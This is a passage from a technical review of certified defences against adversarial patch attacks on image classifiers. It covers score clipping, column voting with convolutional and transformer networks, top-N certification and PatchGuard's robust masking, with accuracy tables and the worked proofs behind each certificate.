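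Xiang and colleagues certified more images than Clipped BagNet on all three datasets by masking the strongest region for each class. They say this is partly because of their training method and partly because squashing leaves the patch's scores in the total.

### Tests with noise, rotation and changes in brightness

A certificate applies to an image file in which only the patch has changed. Photographs also vary with camera noise, angle and lighting. Kurdenkova, Cherepnina and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of transformations on the success of adversarial attacks*, tested Clipped BagNet under such conditions. They compared a version with 33-pixel regions to ResNet-18, using 3,273 test images from ten ImageNet classes.

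Their main attack had full access to each network. It divided the image into a grid of squares the size of the patch and tried to find a successful patch in each square in turn, stopping when the label changed. The researchers then altered the finished images and classified them again. They rotated the images by up to 10 degrees and shrank them by up to 20%, changed the brightness by up to 5% of the full range, or added random noise with a standard deviation of 10% of that range. The last row of the table combines all these changes.

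| Change to the image | ResNet-18, no patch | Clipped BagNet, no patch | ResNet-18, 32-pixel patch | Clipped BagNet, 32-pixel patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 67.5% | 2.7% | 55.5% |
| Rotation and scaling | 69.6% | 63.5% | 61.5% | 60.9% |
| Brightness | 78.7% | 66.8% | 23.6% | 61.6% |
| Noise | 71.5% | 26.2% | 32.4% | 24.6% |
| All combined | 62.6% | 26.3% | 56.9% | 25.9% |

The defence worked well without any alterations. With the patch applied, Clipped BagNet kept 55.5% accuracy, while ResNet-18 fell to 2.7%. Even with a 60-pixel patch, which covers 7% of the image, Clipped BagNet kept 39.8%, compared with 0.7% for ResNet-18.

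Noise reversed the result. On images without a patch, it lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by only 7.5 points but lowered Clipped BagNet's by 41.3, to 26.2%. Adding a patch then made little further difference to Clipped BagNet. With all the changes combined, ResNet-18 was more accurate at every patch size tested.

Clipped BagNet may do poorly on noisy images because its regions are small, and a region 33 pixels wide has fewer pixels over which random errors can cancel out. The squashing may also contribute, because it reduces the influence of the few regions that still produce a clear score. The experiment didn't include a BagNet without squashing, so it can't separate the two explanations. A version of Clipped BagNet also trained with masking did somewhat better on noisy images, at 37.3%, but still far worse than ResNet-18.

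ResNet-18 recovered after rotation mainly because the attacker had fitted the patch to exact pixel positions, so even a slight rotation spoiled it. An attacker who expects such changes can optimise the patch over many random rotations and brightness levels, much as Brown and colleagues did for their printed toaster sticker. Kurdenkova and colleagues describe this method but didn't use it against the networks. Their figures for altered images therefore probably overstate how well both networks would do against a determined attacker.

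Clipped BagNet's 55.5% is likewise only an upper bound on its accuracy against the best attack, because the grid contains only 49 of the more than 37,000 possible positions for a 32-pixel patch. Squashing could also make this kind of attack less effective without making the network safer. The attack improves the patch by following the slope of the network's output, which almost disappears where the squashing curve is flat. The curve's slope at a score of 60 is about one fourteenth of its slope at 20. This makes it hard for the attack to find a way to lower a high score for the true class, even if one exists.

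Clipped BagNet offered little benefit against a weaker attack from a public software library. That attack moved the patch to a random position at every step, so the patch was less closely fitted to any one position. Against 32-pixel patches, ResNet-18 kept 77.5% accuracy and Clipped BagNet kept 65.8%. Clipped BagNet was more accurate only against 60-pixel patches, with 60.1% compared with 56.6% for ResNet-18. Kurdenkova and colleagues conclude that the defence is worth using only when the images are of good quality and the attack would seriously damage an undefended network.

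They also tried the same tanh function on ResNet-18. On 1,000 test images, its clean accuracy was practically unchanged at 79.2%, and its accuracy on images attacked with 32-pixel patches was 56.7%. This suggests that very large scores cause much of the harm in an ordinary network, which Xiang and colleagues' experiment with ResNet-50 did not settle. The evidence is tentative because the patches may have been made for ResNet-18 without the function, and some other rows in the same table appear to be mixed up.

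### Medians and trimmed means

Clipping requires the designer to choose a range, and squashing requires a curve. The median and the truncated or trimmed mean, which Xiang and colleagues suggested for patch defences, might avoid this choice. They left both to future work and gave no accuracy figures, but one can still work out what kind of guarantee each would give.

The classifier could use the median of the 676 scores for each class as the class's total. An attacker who changes 36 of the scores can then move the median by at most 36 places in the sorted list. The true class is therefore certain to win if its score 36 places below the middle is higher than every rival's score 36 places above the middle. This guarantee doesn't require a limit on the size of scores, but it does require the true class to score well in about half of the image, and BagNet's training doesn't encourage this.

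Another problem with comparing pairs of classes by their median score difference across regions is that, with three or more classes, there may be no overall winner. Suppose class A scores 3, 1 and 2 in three regions, class B scores 2, 3 and 1, and class C scores 1, 2 and 3. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by a median of 1. Ranking the classes by their own median scores avoids this cycle, but here all three medians are 2, so the classes tie.

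A trimmed mean removes a fixed number of the highest and lowest scores for each class and averages the rest. If it removes at least k at each end, every remaining score lies within the range of the untouched scores, whatever the attacker does. For BagNet-17 and a 32-pixel patch, it must discard the 36 highest and 36 lowest of each class's 676 scores. The 36 highest may include most of the evidence for the right class. In Image 2, removing even one score at each end discards A's score of 60, and B wins.

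Xiang and colleagues discuss using something close to a trimmed mean to handle several patches. The classifier would remove the highest individual scores for each class, wherever they lie in the image, and add up the rest. They show that this limits a wrong class's score as effectively as removing one square window of scores. However, the true class loses more, because the classifier can remove its highest scores from all over the image. They therefore expect a lower certified accuracy than with a single window.

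A network trained with a median in place might learn to spread its evidence more evenly, but the training would be slow. For each class, only the middle one or two of the 676 scores affect the result, so each training image would provide a correction for very few regions.

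## 2020 to 2022: giving each region one vote

Counting votes limits each region's influence more tightly than clipping or squashing its scores. Each region votes for a class, and the class with the most votes wins. A region that barely favours a class counts as much as one that strongly favours it, so an attacker gains nothing from very large scores. Levine and Feizi (2020) used this principle to build a certified defence, now known as de-randomized smoothing, in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*.

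### Classifying one column at a time

Randomized smoothing defences classify many randomly altered copies of an image and return the most common answer. An earlier version by Levine and Feizi kept a few randomly chosen pixels in each copy and blanked out the rest. It works poorly against patches, because scattered pixels are likely to include at least one that the attacker controls. In an 8 × 8 pixel image with a 3 × 3 patch, four random pixels include an attacked one 46% of the time. A 2 × 2 block overlaps the patch in only 25% of its possible positions and also shows a connected piece of the picture.

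De-randomized smoothing keeps one area of the image, either a square block or a full-height column, and blanks out the rest, a step called ablation. The base classifier, a neural network trained on images blanked out this way, classifies what remains. The defence repeats this for every position, letting blocks and columns wrap around the edges, and counts each classification as one vote.

A CIFAR-10 image has only 32 column positions and 1,024 block positions, so the defence can try them all and count the votes exactly. A random sample gives an estimate, and the certificate has to allow for its error. In Levine and Feizi's CIFAR-10 tests, trying every column instead of sampling raised certified accuracy from 50.4% to 57.4%.

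The base classifier can vote for several classes per column, or for none. It converts its scores into shares that add up to 1, then votes for every class whose share exceeds a threshold θ. With θ = 0.3, it can vote for up to three classes per column, which helps when similar classes are hard to tell apart. If no share exceeds the threshold, it abstains.

Abstaining matters most when many columns are empty. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on a black background, columns at the edge are often empty, and a forced vote would go to an arbitrary class. Allowing columns to abstain or vote for several classes raised the best certified accuracy for column voting on MNIST from 22.2% to 53.2%. On CIFAR-10, where almost every column contains part of a scene, the gain was less than one percentage point.

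### Why the lead must exceed 2k

If the patch is p pixels wide and the column r pixels wide, the patch touches

k = p + r − 1

columns. This is the earlier formula for affected outputs with a spacing of one pixel. For square blocks, k = (p + r − 1)².

In the worst case, all k touched columns voted for the true class before the attack and vote for its strongest rival afterwards. The true class loses k votes and the rival gains k, so the lead shrinks by 2k. The prediction is safe if the true class leads every rival by more than 2k votes on the clean image. A lead of exactly 2k could end in a tie, which Levine and Feizi break in favor of the class with the lower index, so that lead is enough if the true class has a lower index than the rival.

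The same condition follows from the general rule U > k(H − L). Each vote is either 0 or 1, so the true class needs a lead of more than k in the untouched regions. The touched regions supplied at most k of its original lead, so an original lead above 2k guarantees this. The test is stricter than necessary when some touched regions already voted for the rival. In 2021, Metzen and Yatsura used a tighter test that accounts for the votes' locations.

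An attacker's influence depends on how much one region can change the result compared with what an ordinary region contributes. Limiting scores to the range from 0 to 1 would not reduce that influence by itself, since dividing every score by 1,000 also produces small numbers without changing this ratio. In Clipped BagNet, one region touched by the patch could cancel about 18 ordinary regions where the true class scored 6 and its rival 2, whereas with votes it can cancel only one.

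In the ten-region example, where the patch touches two regions, the votes are as follows.

| Image | Votes for A | Votes for B |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1, no attack | 10 | 0 |
| Image 1, worst attack | 8 | 2 |
| Image 2, no attack | 1 | 9 |

Image 1 is safe because its lead of 10 exceeds 2k = 4. It would stay safe even if a patch touched four regions. Image 2 is misclassified even without an attack, because A's score of 60 earns only one vote, while B's nine scores of 2 earn nine.

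A threshold could correct the result for Image 2. If a region needed a raw score of at least 5 to vote, the nine weak regions would abstain and A would win 1 to 0. But a one-vote lead is too small to certify, and a patch over the animal's face would remove it. Levine and Feizi's own threshold wouldn't help, because it applies to shares rather than raw scores. With only two classes, a score of 2 against 0 gives B a share of 88%, so the weak regions would still vote.

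### Choosing the width and shape

Column width involves the same trade-off as the size of BagNet's regions. The table shows this trade-off on CIFAR-10 for a 5×5-pixel patch, using Levine and Feizi's validation results at θ = 0.3.

| Column width | Value of 2k (out of 32 columns) | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 72.6% | 50.9% |
| 4 | 16 | 84.0% | 58.1% |
| 8 | 24 | 90.7% | 52.9% |
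| 11 | 30 | 92.3% | 45.1% |

At a width of 11, certification requires nearly unanimous votes, yet the defence still certifies 45.1% of the images. In many CIFAR-10 images, almost every column of that width evidently contains enough information to identify the right class. The best width hardly depended on patch size, so the defender can use one trained network for several sizes and only has to repeat the final comparison with a different k.

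Columns 4 pixels wide certified 58.1% of the validation images, slightly more than the 56.1% certified with the best block size, 12 pixels. The two settings are unusually well matched, because in both the patch can affect exactly a quarter of the votes and the areas contain similar numbers of pixels (128 for columns and 144 for blocks). Blocks had higher clean accuracy, at 86.4%. A column spans the full height of the picture, which may make it more likely to include part of the object, but Levine and Feizi didn't test this explanation.

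### Accuracy compared with squashing

On the CIFAR-10 test images, column voting reached 83.8% clean and 57.6% certified accuracy against the 5-pixel patch. The older method by Chiang and colleagues reached 47.8% and 30.3%.

On ImageNet, which was much harder, Levine and Feizi measured 44.6% clean accuracy and 13.9% certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the image. With their 25-pixel columns, the 42-pixel patch touches 66 of 299 columns, so the true class needs a lead of more than 132 votes to be certified. Local gradient smoothing, a well-known uncertified defence, retained accuracy close to the certified 13.9% once Chiang and colleagues had designed an attack for it. Its clean accuracy was much higher, at 71%, but it offered no guarantee against a stronger attack.

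Xiang and colleagues compared column voting with Clipped BagNet on the same datasets.

| Dataset and patch size | Clipped BagNet, clean | Clipped BagNet, certified | Column voting, clean | Column voting, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, 2% | 94.9% | 60.9% | 92.1% | 79.1% |
| ImageNet, 2% | 49.5% | 7.1% | 44.4% | 14.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2.4% | 84.2% | 9.3% | 83.9% | 56.2% |

Column voting certifies more images on all three datasets but slightly lowers clean accuracy. The largest gain is on CIFAR-10, where small square regions contain little evidence. But the two defences use differently shaped regions and also combine them differently, so it is unclear from the table how much of the gain comes from voting.

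Another experiment by Xiang and colleagues suggests that a network needs to be trained for voting. Within their own defence, which also masks suspicious regions, they replaced BagNet-17's local scores with votes. On ImageNette with a 1% patch, clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7% and certified accuracy from 89.0% to 77.3%. With the column network, the same change raised certified accuracy from 76.9% to 82.5%. They attribute the difference to training. BagNet learns to classify from the sum of its local scores, while the column network learns to classify each column by itself.

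The certificate covers only patches. Small changes spread over the whole image affect every column at once. Under such an attack, Levine and Feizi's network was somewhat less accurate than an undefended one.

### The cost of many passes

BagNet computes all its local scores in one pass, while de-randomized smoothing runs the base classifier once for each column. On ImageNette, Xiang and colleagues found that BagNet-17 took 12.1 milliseconds per image and de-randomized smoothing took 387.9. That delay would be a serious problem for a camera that has to process many frames a second.

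Blocks take far more computation than columns because they can move in two directions. A 224-by-224-pixel image has 50,176 block positions. Even on the small CIFAR-10 images, Levine and Feizi needed about 170 milliseconds of GPU time per image for blocks, but only 6 for columns.

### Voting with random crops

A defence can save time by classifying only a sample of the possible regions. Lin, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness Against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Randomized Cropping*, classify random crops of the image independently and take a majority vote. They report better certified accuracy and speed than earlier defences on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

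If a defence samples crops at random, its guarantee has to allow for some probability of error. Suppose a patch overlaps a quarter of all possible crops and the defence draws 100 at random. On average the patch touches 25 of them, but in an unlucky draw it might touch 35. De-randomized smoothing avoids this uncertainty by trying every position.

Lin and colleagues say their method is particularly effective against patches that have undergone affine transformations such as rotation or stretching, which happen when a camera views a sticker from an angle. These changes affect column voting because k depends on the patch's width. Turning a 32-pixel square patch by 45 degrees makes it about 45 pixels wide, so it touches about 63 columns of width 19 instead of 50. A long horizontal strip of the same area would touch even more.

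*Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) later gave a less favourable account of random cropping's accuracy. It describes the method's performance as similar to that of Levine and Feizi's method, with better guarantees against worst-case transformations of a patch.

### Vision transformers as voters

Salman and colleagues kept Levine and Feizi's voting rule and certificate but replaced the base classifier, a convolutional ResNet, with a vision transformer. A vision transformer divides an image into squares, typically 16 pixels wide, and represents each as a vector called a token. Its attention layers combine information from all the tokens, so an adversarial patch can influence every token if the transformer processes the whole image. Here the transformer classifies each column separately, so the patch can't affect the classification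 of columns it doesn't touch.

Transformers suit this task because they accept any subset of the tokens. A ResNet has to process the blank part of the image too, but a transformer can drop every token whose square is completely blank. Each token's position is encoded before any tokens are dropped, so the network still has the locations of those that remain. A 224 × 224 pixel image has 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. A column 19 pixels wide overlaps two or three columns of squares, so the network processes only 28 or 42 tokens. Dropping the others barely changed accuracy.

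The table gives Salman and colleagues' results on ImageNet for a 32-pixel patch, which covers 2% of the image. ViT-S is a transformer about the size of ResNet-50, and ViT-B is about four times as large.

| Base classifier | Column width | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Seconds for 1,024 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 19 | 51.5% | 18.3% | 149.5 |
| ViT-S | 19 | 63.5% | 31.6% | 14.0 |
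| ViT-B | 19 | 69.3% | 38.3% | 31.5 |
| ViT-B | 37 | 73.2% | 38.2% | 58.7 |
| ViT-B, every tenth column | 19 | 68.3% | 36.9% | 3.2 |

Changing the network from ResNet-50 to ViT-S raised certified accuracy by 13 points and made voting more than ten times faster. Using wider columns then brought ViT-B's clean accuracy to within 3 points of an ordinary ResNet-50's 76.1% and barely lowered certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy had been steep.

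The last row uses a stride of 10, so the defence classifies only every tenth column. This leaves 23 votes instead of 224, and the patch touches at most ⌈(32 + 19 − 1)/10⌉ = 5 columns. A 23-pixel patch, covering 1% of the image, also gives 5 after rounding up, which is why certified accuracy is 36.9% for both sizes. With this stride, ViT-B takes about five times as long as a single pass of ResNet-50.

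Speed also made it practical to test blocks on ImageNet. Salman and colleagues tried several block sizes and strides, but for ViT-B, blocks gave certified accuracy up to 5 points lower than columns did. A 32-pixel patch touches about 22% of the votes with either 75-pixel-wide blocks or 19-pixel-wide columns, and the blocks contain more pixels. Columns therefore seem to have an advantage on these images beyond the number of votes the attacker controls.

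Better training accounts for some of the improvement over 2020. Salman and colleagues found that ResNet-50 soon began to memorise its blanked training images, and that stopping training earlier helped considerably. They also started from networks already trained on ordinary images. Training ResNet-50 on columns 37 pixels wide instead of 19 raised its certified accuracy from 18% to 27% and narrowed its gap to the transformer from 13 points to 6.

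*Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) concentrated on training. Its defence, ECViT, learns in stages to fill in missing parts of an image. It first uses about 60% of an image to reconstruct all of it, then a band covering 30% to reconstruct 60%, and finally a band as wide as voting requires to reconstruct 30%. The network predicts compact codes for the missing squares rather than their exact pixels, and learns to classify the image at the same time.

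ECViT also restricts attention to the tokens within each band, so several bands can be processed in one pass. With ViT-B and bands 37 pixels wide, it reached 78.6% clean accuracy and 41.7% certified accuracy against the 2% patch. Voting on 1,024 images took 40.5 seconds, compared with 136.8 seconds for Chen and colleagues' ordinary ViT-B. Certified accuracy fell to about 17% when the patch covered 10% of the image.

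ECViT's certified accuracy was about 10 percentage points higher than the 31.9% that Chen and colleagues got from a ViT-B trained for ordinary column voting. But Salman and colleagues had already reached 38.2% with the same architecture and column width, only 3.5 points below ECViT.

Chen and colleagues' results also complicate the claim that transformers are better suited to voting. With ordinary column voting, ResNeXt-101, a convolutional network about the size of ViT-B, certified 36.7% of the images, nearly 5 percentage points more than ViT-B, but took over four times as long. Transformers' advantage in speed is therefore much better established than their advantage in accuracy, which seems to depend heavily on training.

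In 2022, Li and colleagues introduced ViP, a third transformer defence in the same family. In their 2026 work on MRCert, Zhou and colleagues group ViP with Salman and colleagues' method. Their state-of-the-art baseline is a more recent defence that uses the same voting approach.

### Vote-based defences in 2025 and 2026

Large or multiple patches remain difficult for voting because the attacker can control too many votes. Khanal, Faid and Narayan (2025) point out in *Filtered-ViT* that most defences assume a single patch. If the columns are 19 pixels wide, four patches of 1% each, spread across a 224-pixel image, can touch 164 of its 224 columns. The true class would then need a lead of more than 328 votes, which is impossible with only 224 votes. Filtered-ViT replaces voting with a form of median filtering that suppresses suspicious areas, and it was 46.3% accurate on ImageNet when attacked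 with four such patches.

Another response is to give a weaker guarantee, that the right answer stays among the top N labels. This is useful in applications that show the user a list of likely answers, such as a shopping app that identifies a product from a photograph. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed a vote-based method for this, called CostCert, in *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*.

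Earlier methods compared the true class with one rival at a time, each time assuming that the rival would receive all the votes the attacker controlled. This overstates the danger when an attack succeeds only if several rivals overtake the true class. In an example from the CostCert paper, 17 regions cast 9 votes for "panda", 4 for "cat" and 4 for "dog", and the patch touches 3 of the panda votes, leaving panda with 6. Either rival alone could reach 7, so the older test guarantees panda only third place. But the attacker has just 3 votes to distribute and would need 4 to bring both rivals level with panda, 2 for each. CostCert makes this calculation for every patch position and guarantees that panda stays in the top two.

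The difference becomes large on ImageNet with a patch 96 pixels wide, which covers about 18% of a 224-pixel image. With 19-pixel columns, such a patch could change 114 of the 224 votes, so no vote-based test could guarantee first place. The older test would also fail for any list shorter than the full 1,000 labels, because every rival could receive 114 votes and the true class could keep at most 110. When Zhou and colleagues applied PatchGuard, the defence by Xiang and colleagues, to a vision transformer, its certified accuracy at this patch size was zero. CostCert certified up to 57.3% of the images, but with the weaker guarantee that the right label stays on the list.

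## 2020 to 2021: masking the region with the strongest evidence

PatchGuard, introduced by Xiang and colleagues in 2020, tries to remove the patch's contribution from the total, whereas clipping and voting only limit its size. If a patch touches only a few neighbouring outputs, the attacker has to give a wrong class very large scores there, and the defence can use those scores to locate the patch. PatchGuard therefore uses what Xiang and colleagues call robust masking: for each class, it removes the area with the most evidence for that class and adds up the rest.

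### How robust masking works

PatchGuard repeats the same steps for every class:

1. Replace negative local scores with zero.
2. Slide a window over the grid of scores and find the position where the class has the most evidence. The window is just large enough to contain every output that one patch can touch. For BagNet-17 and a 32-pixel patch, it contains 6 × 6 = 36 of the 676 outputs.
3. Divide the evidence in that window by the class's evidence in the whole image. If this share is greater than a threshold T, remove the window.
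4. Add up the remaining scores.

The classifier predicts the class with the largest remaining total. The strongest window is masked separately for each class, so the windows can lie in different places. If a sticker promotes "toaster" in a photograph of a banana, the toaster window will probably lie over the sticker and the banana window over the banana.

By default T is 0, so the defence masks a window for every class with any evidence, even on a clean image. This means it doesn't need to detect whether an image has been attacked.

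In the ten-region example, the window covers two neighbouring regions. The attack on Image 1 is the one that beat the plain average. It sets A's score to 0 and B's to 17 in both regions it touches.

| Image | A before masking | A after masking | B before masking | B after masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1, no attack | 60 | 48 | 20 | 16 |
| Image 1, attacked | 48 | 36 | 50 | 16 |
| Image 2, no attack | 60 | 0 | 18 | 14 |

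In the attacked Image 1, B's strongest window is the patch, so B loses all 34 points the attacker gave it. A loses 12 points of genuine evidence and still wins 36 to 16. Raising B's scores to 17,000 would not help the attacker, because the mask would remove those too.

Robust masking misclassifies image 2 even without an attack. All the evidence for A lies in one region, so the mask removes it and B wins by 14 to 0. If an animal's face is the only evidence for the right class, robust masking can't distinguish it from a patch.

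### The proof in four cases

Suppose the attacker promotes a wrong class. Let t be that class's evidence outside the patch's window, which the attacker can't change, and let e be its evidence inside, which the attacker chooses. If the defence removes a window containing evidence r, the class ends with t + e − r. There are four possibilities:

- The defence removes exactly the patch's window. Then r = e, and the class ends with t.
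- It removes a window that doesn't overlap the patch's window. It picks the window with the most evidence, so r is at least e, and the class ends with at most t.
- It removes a window that partly overlaps the patch's window. The mask then misses some of the attacker's evidence and removes some genuine evidence instead. The removed window had at least as much evidence as the patch's window, and both contained the overlap, so the missed evidence can't exceed the genuine evidence removed. The class again ends with at most t.
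- It removes nothing, because no window's share exceeds T. The patch's window then satisfies e/(t + e) ≤ T, which gives e ≤ tT/(1 − T). The class ends with at most t + tT/(1 − T) = t/(1 − T).

Since t/(1 − T) is never smaller than t, it is an upper limit in all four cases. At T = 0 the limit is t, so no patch can raise a class above the evidence that class already has elsewhere in the image.

### The certificate

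A certificate also needs a lower limit for the true class. The worst an attacker can do at T = 0 is to erase the true class's evidence under the patch, after which the defence removes the strongest window that is left. Let M be the true class's evidence in that remaining window. The true class keeps at least its evidence outside the patch minus M, while a rival has at most its own evidence outside the patch. The true class is therefore certain to win if

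U > M,

where U is its lead over the rival outside the patch, after negative scores have become zero. The defender checks this for every patch position and every rival. In Image 1, U is 32 and M is 12 wherever the patch lies, which gives the same guaranteed result of 36 to 16.

Clipping scores to a range from 0 to H requires U > kH. M is the sum of k scores, each at most H, so it can't exceed kH. Therefore, for the same network and range, masking at T = 0 certifies every image that clipping alone certifies. In Image 1, with a range of 0 to 10, clipping requires a lead of more than 20 and masking requires a lead of more than 12. The same reasoning applies to votes, where H is 1.

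M also depends on the image, so a designer doesn't have to fit a curve to the usual size of a network's scores. If every score were ten times smaller, U and M would be too, and the certificate would still hold.

The disadvantage is that the true class may lose two windows, one to the attacker and one to the defence. With BagNet-17 and a 32-pixel patch, those windows can cover 72 of the 676 outputs, and the true class has to win on the evidence in the remaining outputs.

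Setting T to 1 switches the mask off and leaves a classifier that only clips or counts votes. For this reason, Xiang and colleagues describe Clipped BagNet and de-randomized smoothing as special cases of PatchGuard. In *Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Xiang and Mittal also count the defence ScaleCert as an instance of the same framework, which combines small receptive fields with secure aggregation.

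### Accuracy on three datasets

Xiang and colleagues tested masking on the scores of BagNet-17 and on the outputs of the column networks from de-randomized smoothing.

| Dataset | Patch size | BagNet, clean | BagNet, certified | Columns, clean | Columns, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette | 1% | 95.2% | 89.0% | 92.3% | 83.1% |
| ImageNette | 2% | 95.0% | 86.7% | 92.1% | 79.9% |
| ImageNette | 3% | 94.8% | 83.0% | 92.1% | 76.8% |
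| ImageNet | 1% | 55.1% | 32.3% | 44.1% | 19.7% |
| ImageNet | 2% | 54.6% | 26.0% | 43.6% | 15.7% |
| ImageNet | 3% | 54.1% | 19.7% | 43.0% | 12.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.4% | 84.5% | 63.8% | 84.7% | 69.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | 83.9% | 47.3% | 84.6% | 57.7% |

On ImageNet with a 2% patch, masked BagNet certifies 26.0% of images, compared with 14.0% for column voting and 7.1% for Clipped BagNet. Column voting again does better on CIFAR-10. Masking adds only 4.5 milliseconds per image to BagNet-17's running time.

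Clean accuracy is at most 2.4 percentage points below that of an undefended BagNet-17, which suggests that images like Image 2 are uncommon. In another test that supports this, the researchers removed the same 6 × 6 window of scores from every class in an undefended BagNet-17, trying every possible position. On ImageNette, the network misclassified 4.1% of images with nothing removed, and at least one window position produced a wrong answer for 7.3%. On CIFAR-10, these shares were 14.6% and 27.0%, so many more of those images depend on a single area.

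Similar classes account for much of the low certified accuracy on ImageNet. Against the 2% patch, the correct class is guaranteed to rank first for 26.0% of the images and to rank in the top two for 43.8%. So for many images, only one other class prevents certification. On a two-class task, telling cats from dogs, masked BagNet reached 97.5% clean and 91.4% certified accuracy.

### How much of the gain comes from masking

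Xiang and colleagues attribute PatchGuard's advantage over Clipped BagNet partly to masking and partly to training. PatchGuard's network went through an extra training stage, which they call provable adversarial training, while Clipped BagNet's network had only ordinary training.

In this stage, the network trains for 20 more epochs (passes through the training images) with a 6 × 6 mask over the window that has the most evidence for the true class. Because it must classify each image without the strongest evidence, much as it does during certification, it learns to use evidence from other parts of the image.

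The two defences differ in both respects, so their headline results don't isolate the effect of the aggregation rule. An experiment in the paper's appendix comes closer, since it applies masking to a BagNet-17 with ordinary training. The table compares that model's certified accuracy with the headline results, for 2% patches on the first two datasets and a 2.4% patch on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Clipped BagNet, ordinary training | Masking, ordinary training | Masking, extra training |
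|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette | 60.9% | 83.8% | 86.7% |
| ImageNet | 7.1% | 13.3% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.3% | 31.7% | 47.3% |

On ImageNette, replacing squashing with masking accounts for 22.9 of the 25.8 points gained. On ImageNet it accounts for only 6.2 of 18.9, and the extra training provides the rest. CIFAR-10 lies between the two. The comparison is imperfect because Clipped BagNet used its original settings and the networks may have differed in other ways. Clipped BagNet also didn't receive similar extra training, so it's unclear how much of the gap training alone could have closed.

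Masking adds much less to voting. When the column network's outputs are votes, masking raises certified accuracy on ImageNette from 79.1% to 79.4% against a 2% patch and lowers clean accuracy from 92.1% to 91.8%. Across the five combinations of dataset and patch size with published results on ImageNette and CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rises by 0.2 to 0.7 points. This fits the argument that masking keeps every image the same scores certify without a mask and can certify more, but may lower clean accuracy.

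Xiang and colleagues attribute the gain over voting to location. Suppose eleven regions in a row vote as follows, where C is a correct vote and W a wrong one:

C C W C C W C C W C C

The correct class leads by 8 votes to 3. If the patch touches three regions, the older test requires a lead of more than 6, so it issues no certificate. But any three neighbouring regions include one wrong vote, so the attacker can change only two correct votes, and the correct class would still win by 6 to 5. PatchGuard checks each position separately. Outside the patch, the wrong class has two votes and the correct class has six. The mask removes at most two of those six, so the guaranteed result is 4 to 2.

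### Why the default threshold is zero

A threshold above zero would spare clean images unnecessary masking, but it would also let a patch add evidence up to the threshold without having it masked. The table shows the effect for BagNet-17 on ImageNette with a 2% patch. The second column gives the limit on a rival class's total evidence.

| T | Rival's limit | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Clean images with a window removed |
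|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | t | 95.0% | 86.7% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 1.25t | 94.2% | 79.9% | 22.9% |
| 0.4 | 1.67t | 95.3% | 68.0% | 0.7% |
| 0.6 | 2.5t | 95.5% | 38.7% | 0.05% |
| 0.8 | 5t | 95.5% | 6.2% | 0% |
| 1 | none | 95.5% | 0% | 0% |

Removing a window from every clean image lowers clean accuracy by only half a point, while leaving the mask off removes the guarantee. Certified accuracy is even more sensitive to T on CIFAR-10, where raising T from 0 to 0.2 reduces it from 47.3% to 14.8%.

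Clean accuracy is lowest at T = 0.2, perhaps because the defence treats classes unequally. At T = 0.25 in Image 2, for example, A would lose its 60 points, but B would keep all 18 because its strongest window contains only 22% of its evidence, whereas at T = 0 both would lose a window.

The certified figures for thresholds between 0 and 1 may also be slightly too high. The published proof assumes that the attacker's best move against the true class is to erase its evidence under the patch. This is correct at T = 0 but not always at higher thresholds. In Image 1 with T = 0.3, erasing A's evidence in the two touched regions leaves A with 48 points. Its strongest window holds 12 of them, or 25%, so the defence removes nothing. But the attacker can also raise A's score to 1,000 in a touched region that borders an untouched one, and set it to 0 in the other touched region. The defence then removes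 the inflated region and its untouched neighbour, which leaves A with 42 points, below the supposed minimum of 48. PatchGuard's main results all use T = 0, so this doesn't affect them.

### Region size and type of score

The best region size depends on the dataset and on the patch.

| BagNet region | ImageNette, clean | ImageNette, certified (2%) | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, certified (2.4%) | CIFAR-10, certified (6.2%) |
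|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 pixels | 96.3% | 86.0% | 89.0% | 42.7% | 20.6% |
| 17 pixels | 95.0% | 86.7% | 83.9% | 47.3% | 26.8% |
| 9 pixels | 91.8% | 82.8% | 75.6% | 51.7% | 37.5% |

(The clean figures are for the 2% and 2.4% patches. They vary slightly with patch size because the mask does.)

On ImageNette, using 33-pixel regions instead of 17-pixel regions raises clean accuracy by 1.3 points and lowers certified accuracy by less than one point. Shrinking the regions to 9 pixels lowers both. On CIFAR-10, the smallest regions give the highest certified accuracy, and their advantage grows with patch size, but their clean accuracy is 13.4 points lower than that of the largest regions.

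PatchGuard can mask each region's raw scores, votes or confidences, which are the scores converted into shares that add up to 1. For BagNet-17 and a 2% patch on ImageNette, masking raw scores certifies 86.7% of the images, masking confidences 77.9% and masking votes 74.1%. For the column network, masking confidences certifies 79.9%, masking votes 79.4% and masking raw scores 68.9%. BagNet didn't perform well when trained on summed confidences or votes.

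### Patches of an unexpected size or shape

A defender has to choose the mask size before seeing the patch, but an oversized mask does little harm. With a mask sized for a 4.5% patch, BagNet-17 certifies 86.0% of ImageNette images against a 1% patch, compared with 89.0% with a correctly sized mask. Clean accuracy drops from 95.2% to 94.6%. The proof becomes slightly stronger, because a mask that covers the whole patch also removes some of the rival class's genuine evidence around it.

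A mask that is too small is far more serious. If a patch is 33 pixels wide instead of 32, it can touch 49 of BagNet-17's outputs, and a mask of 36 leaves at least 13 of them in the total. PatchGuard's default settings put no upper limit on scores, so those 13 can outweigh all the others. Clipping degrades more gradually, because the defender can repeat the calculation with k = 49 and still certify images with a large enough lead. Adding an upper limit to PatchGuard would give similar protection, but the defender would again have to choose a range.

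Any mask fails if the patch is large enough. Against a 96-pixel patch, which covers 18% of the image and can hide an entire object, masked BagNet-17 still had 91.1% clean and 50.7% certified accuracy on ImageNette. At 192 pixels the patch can affect every output, so the mask removes all of them and the defence does no better than guessing.

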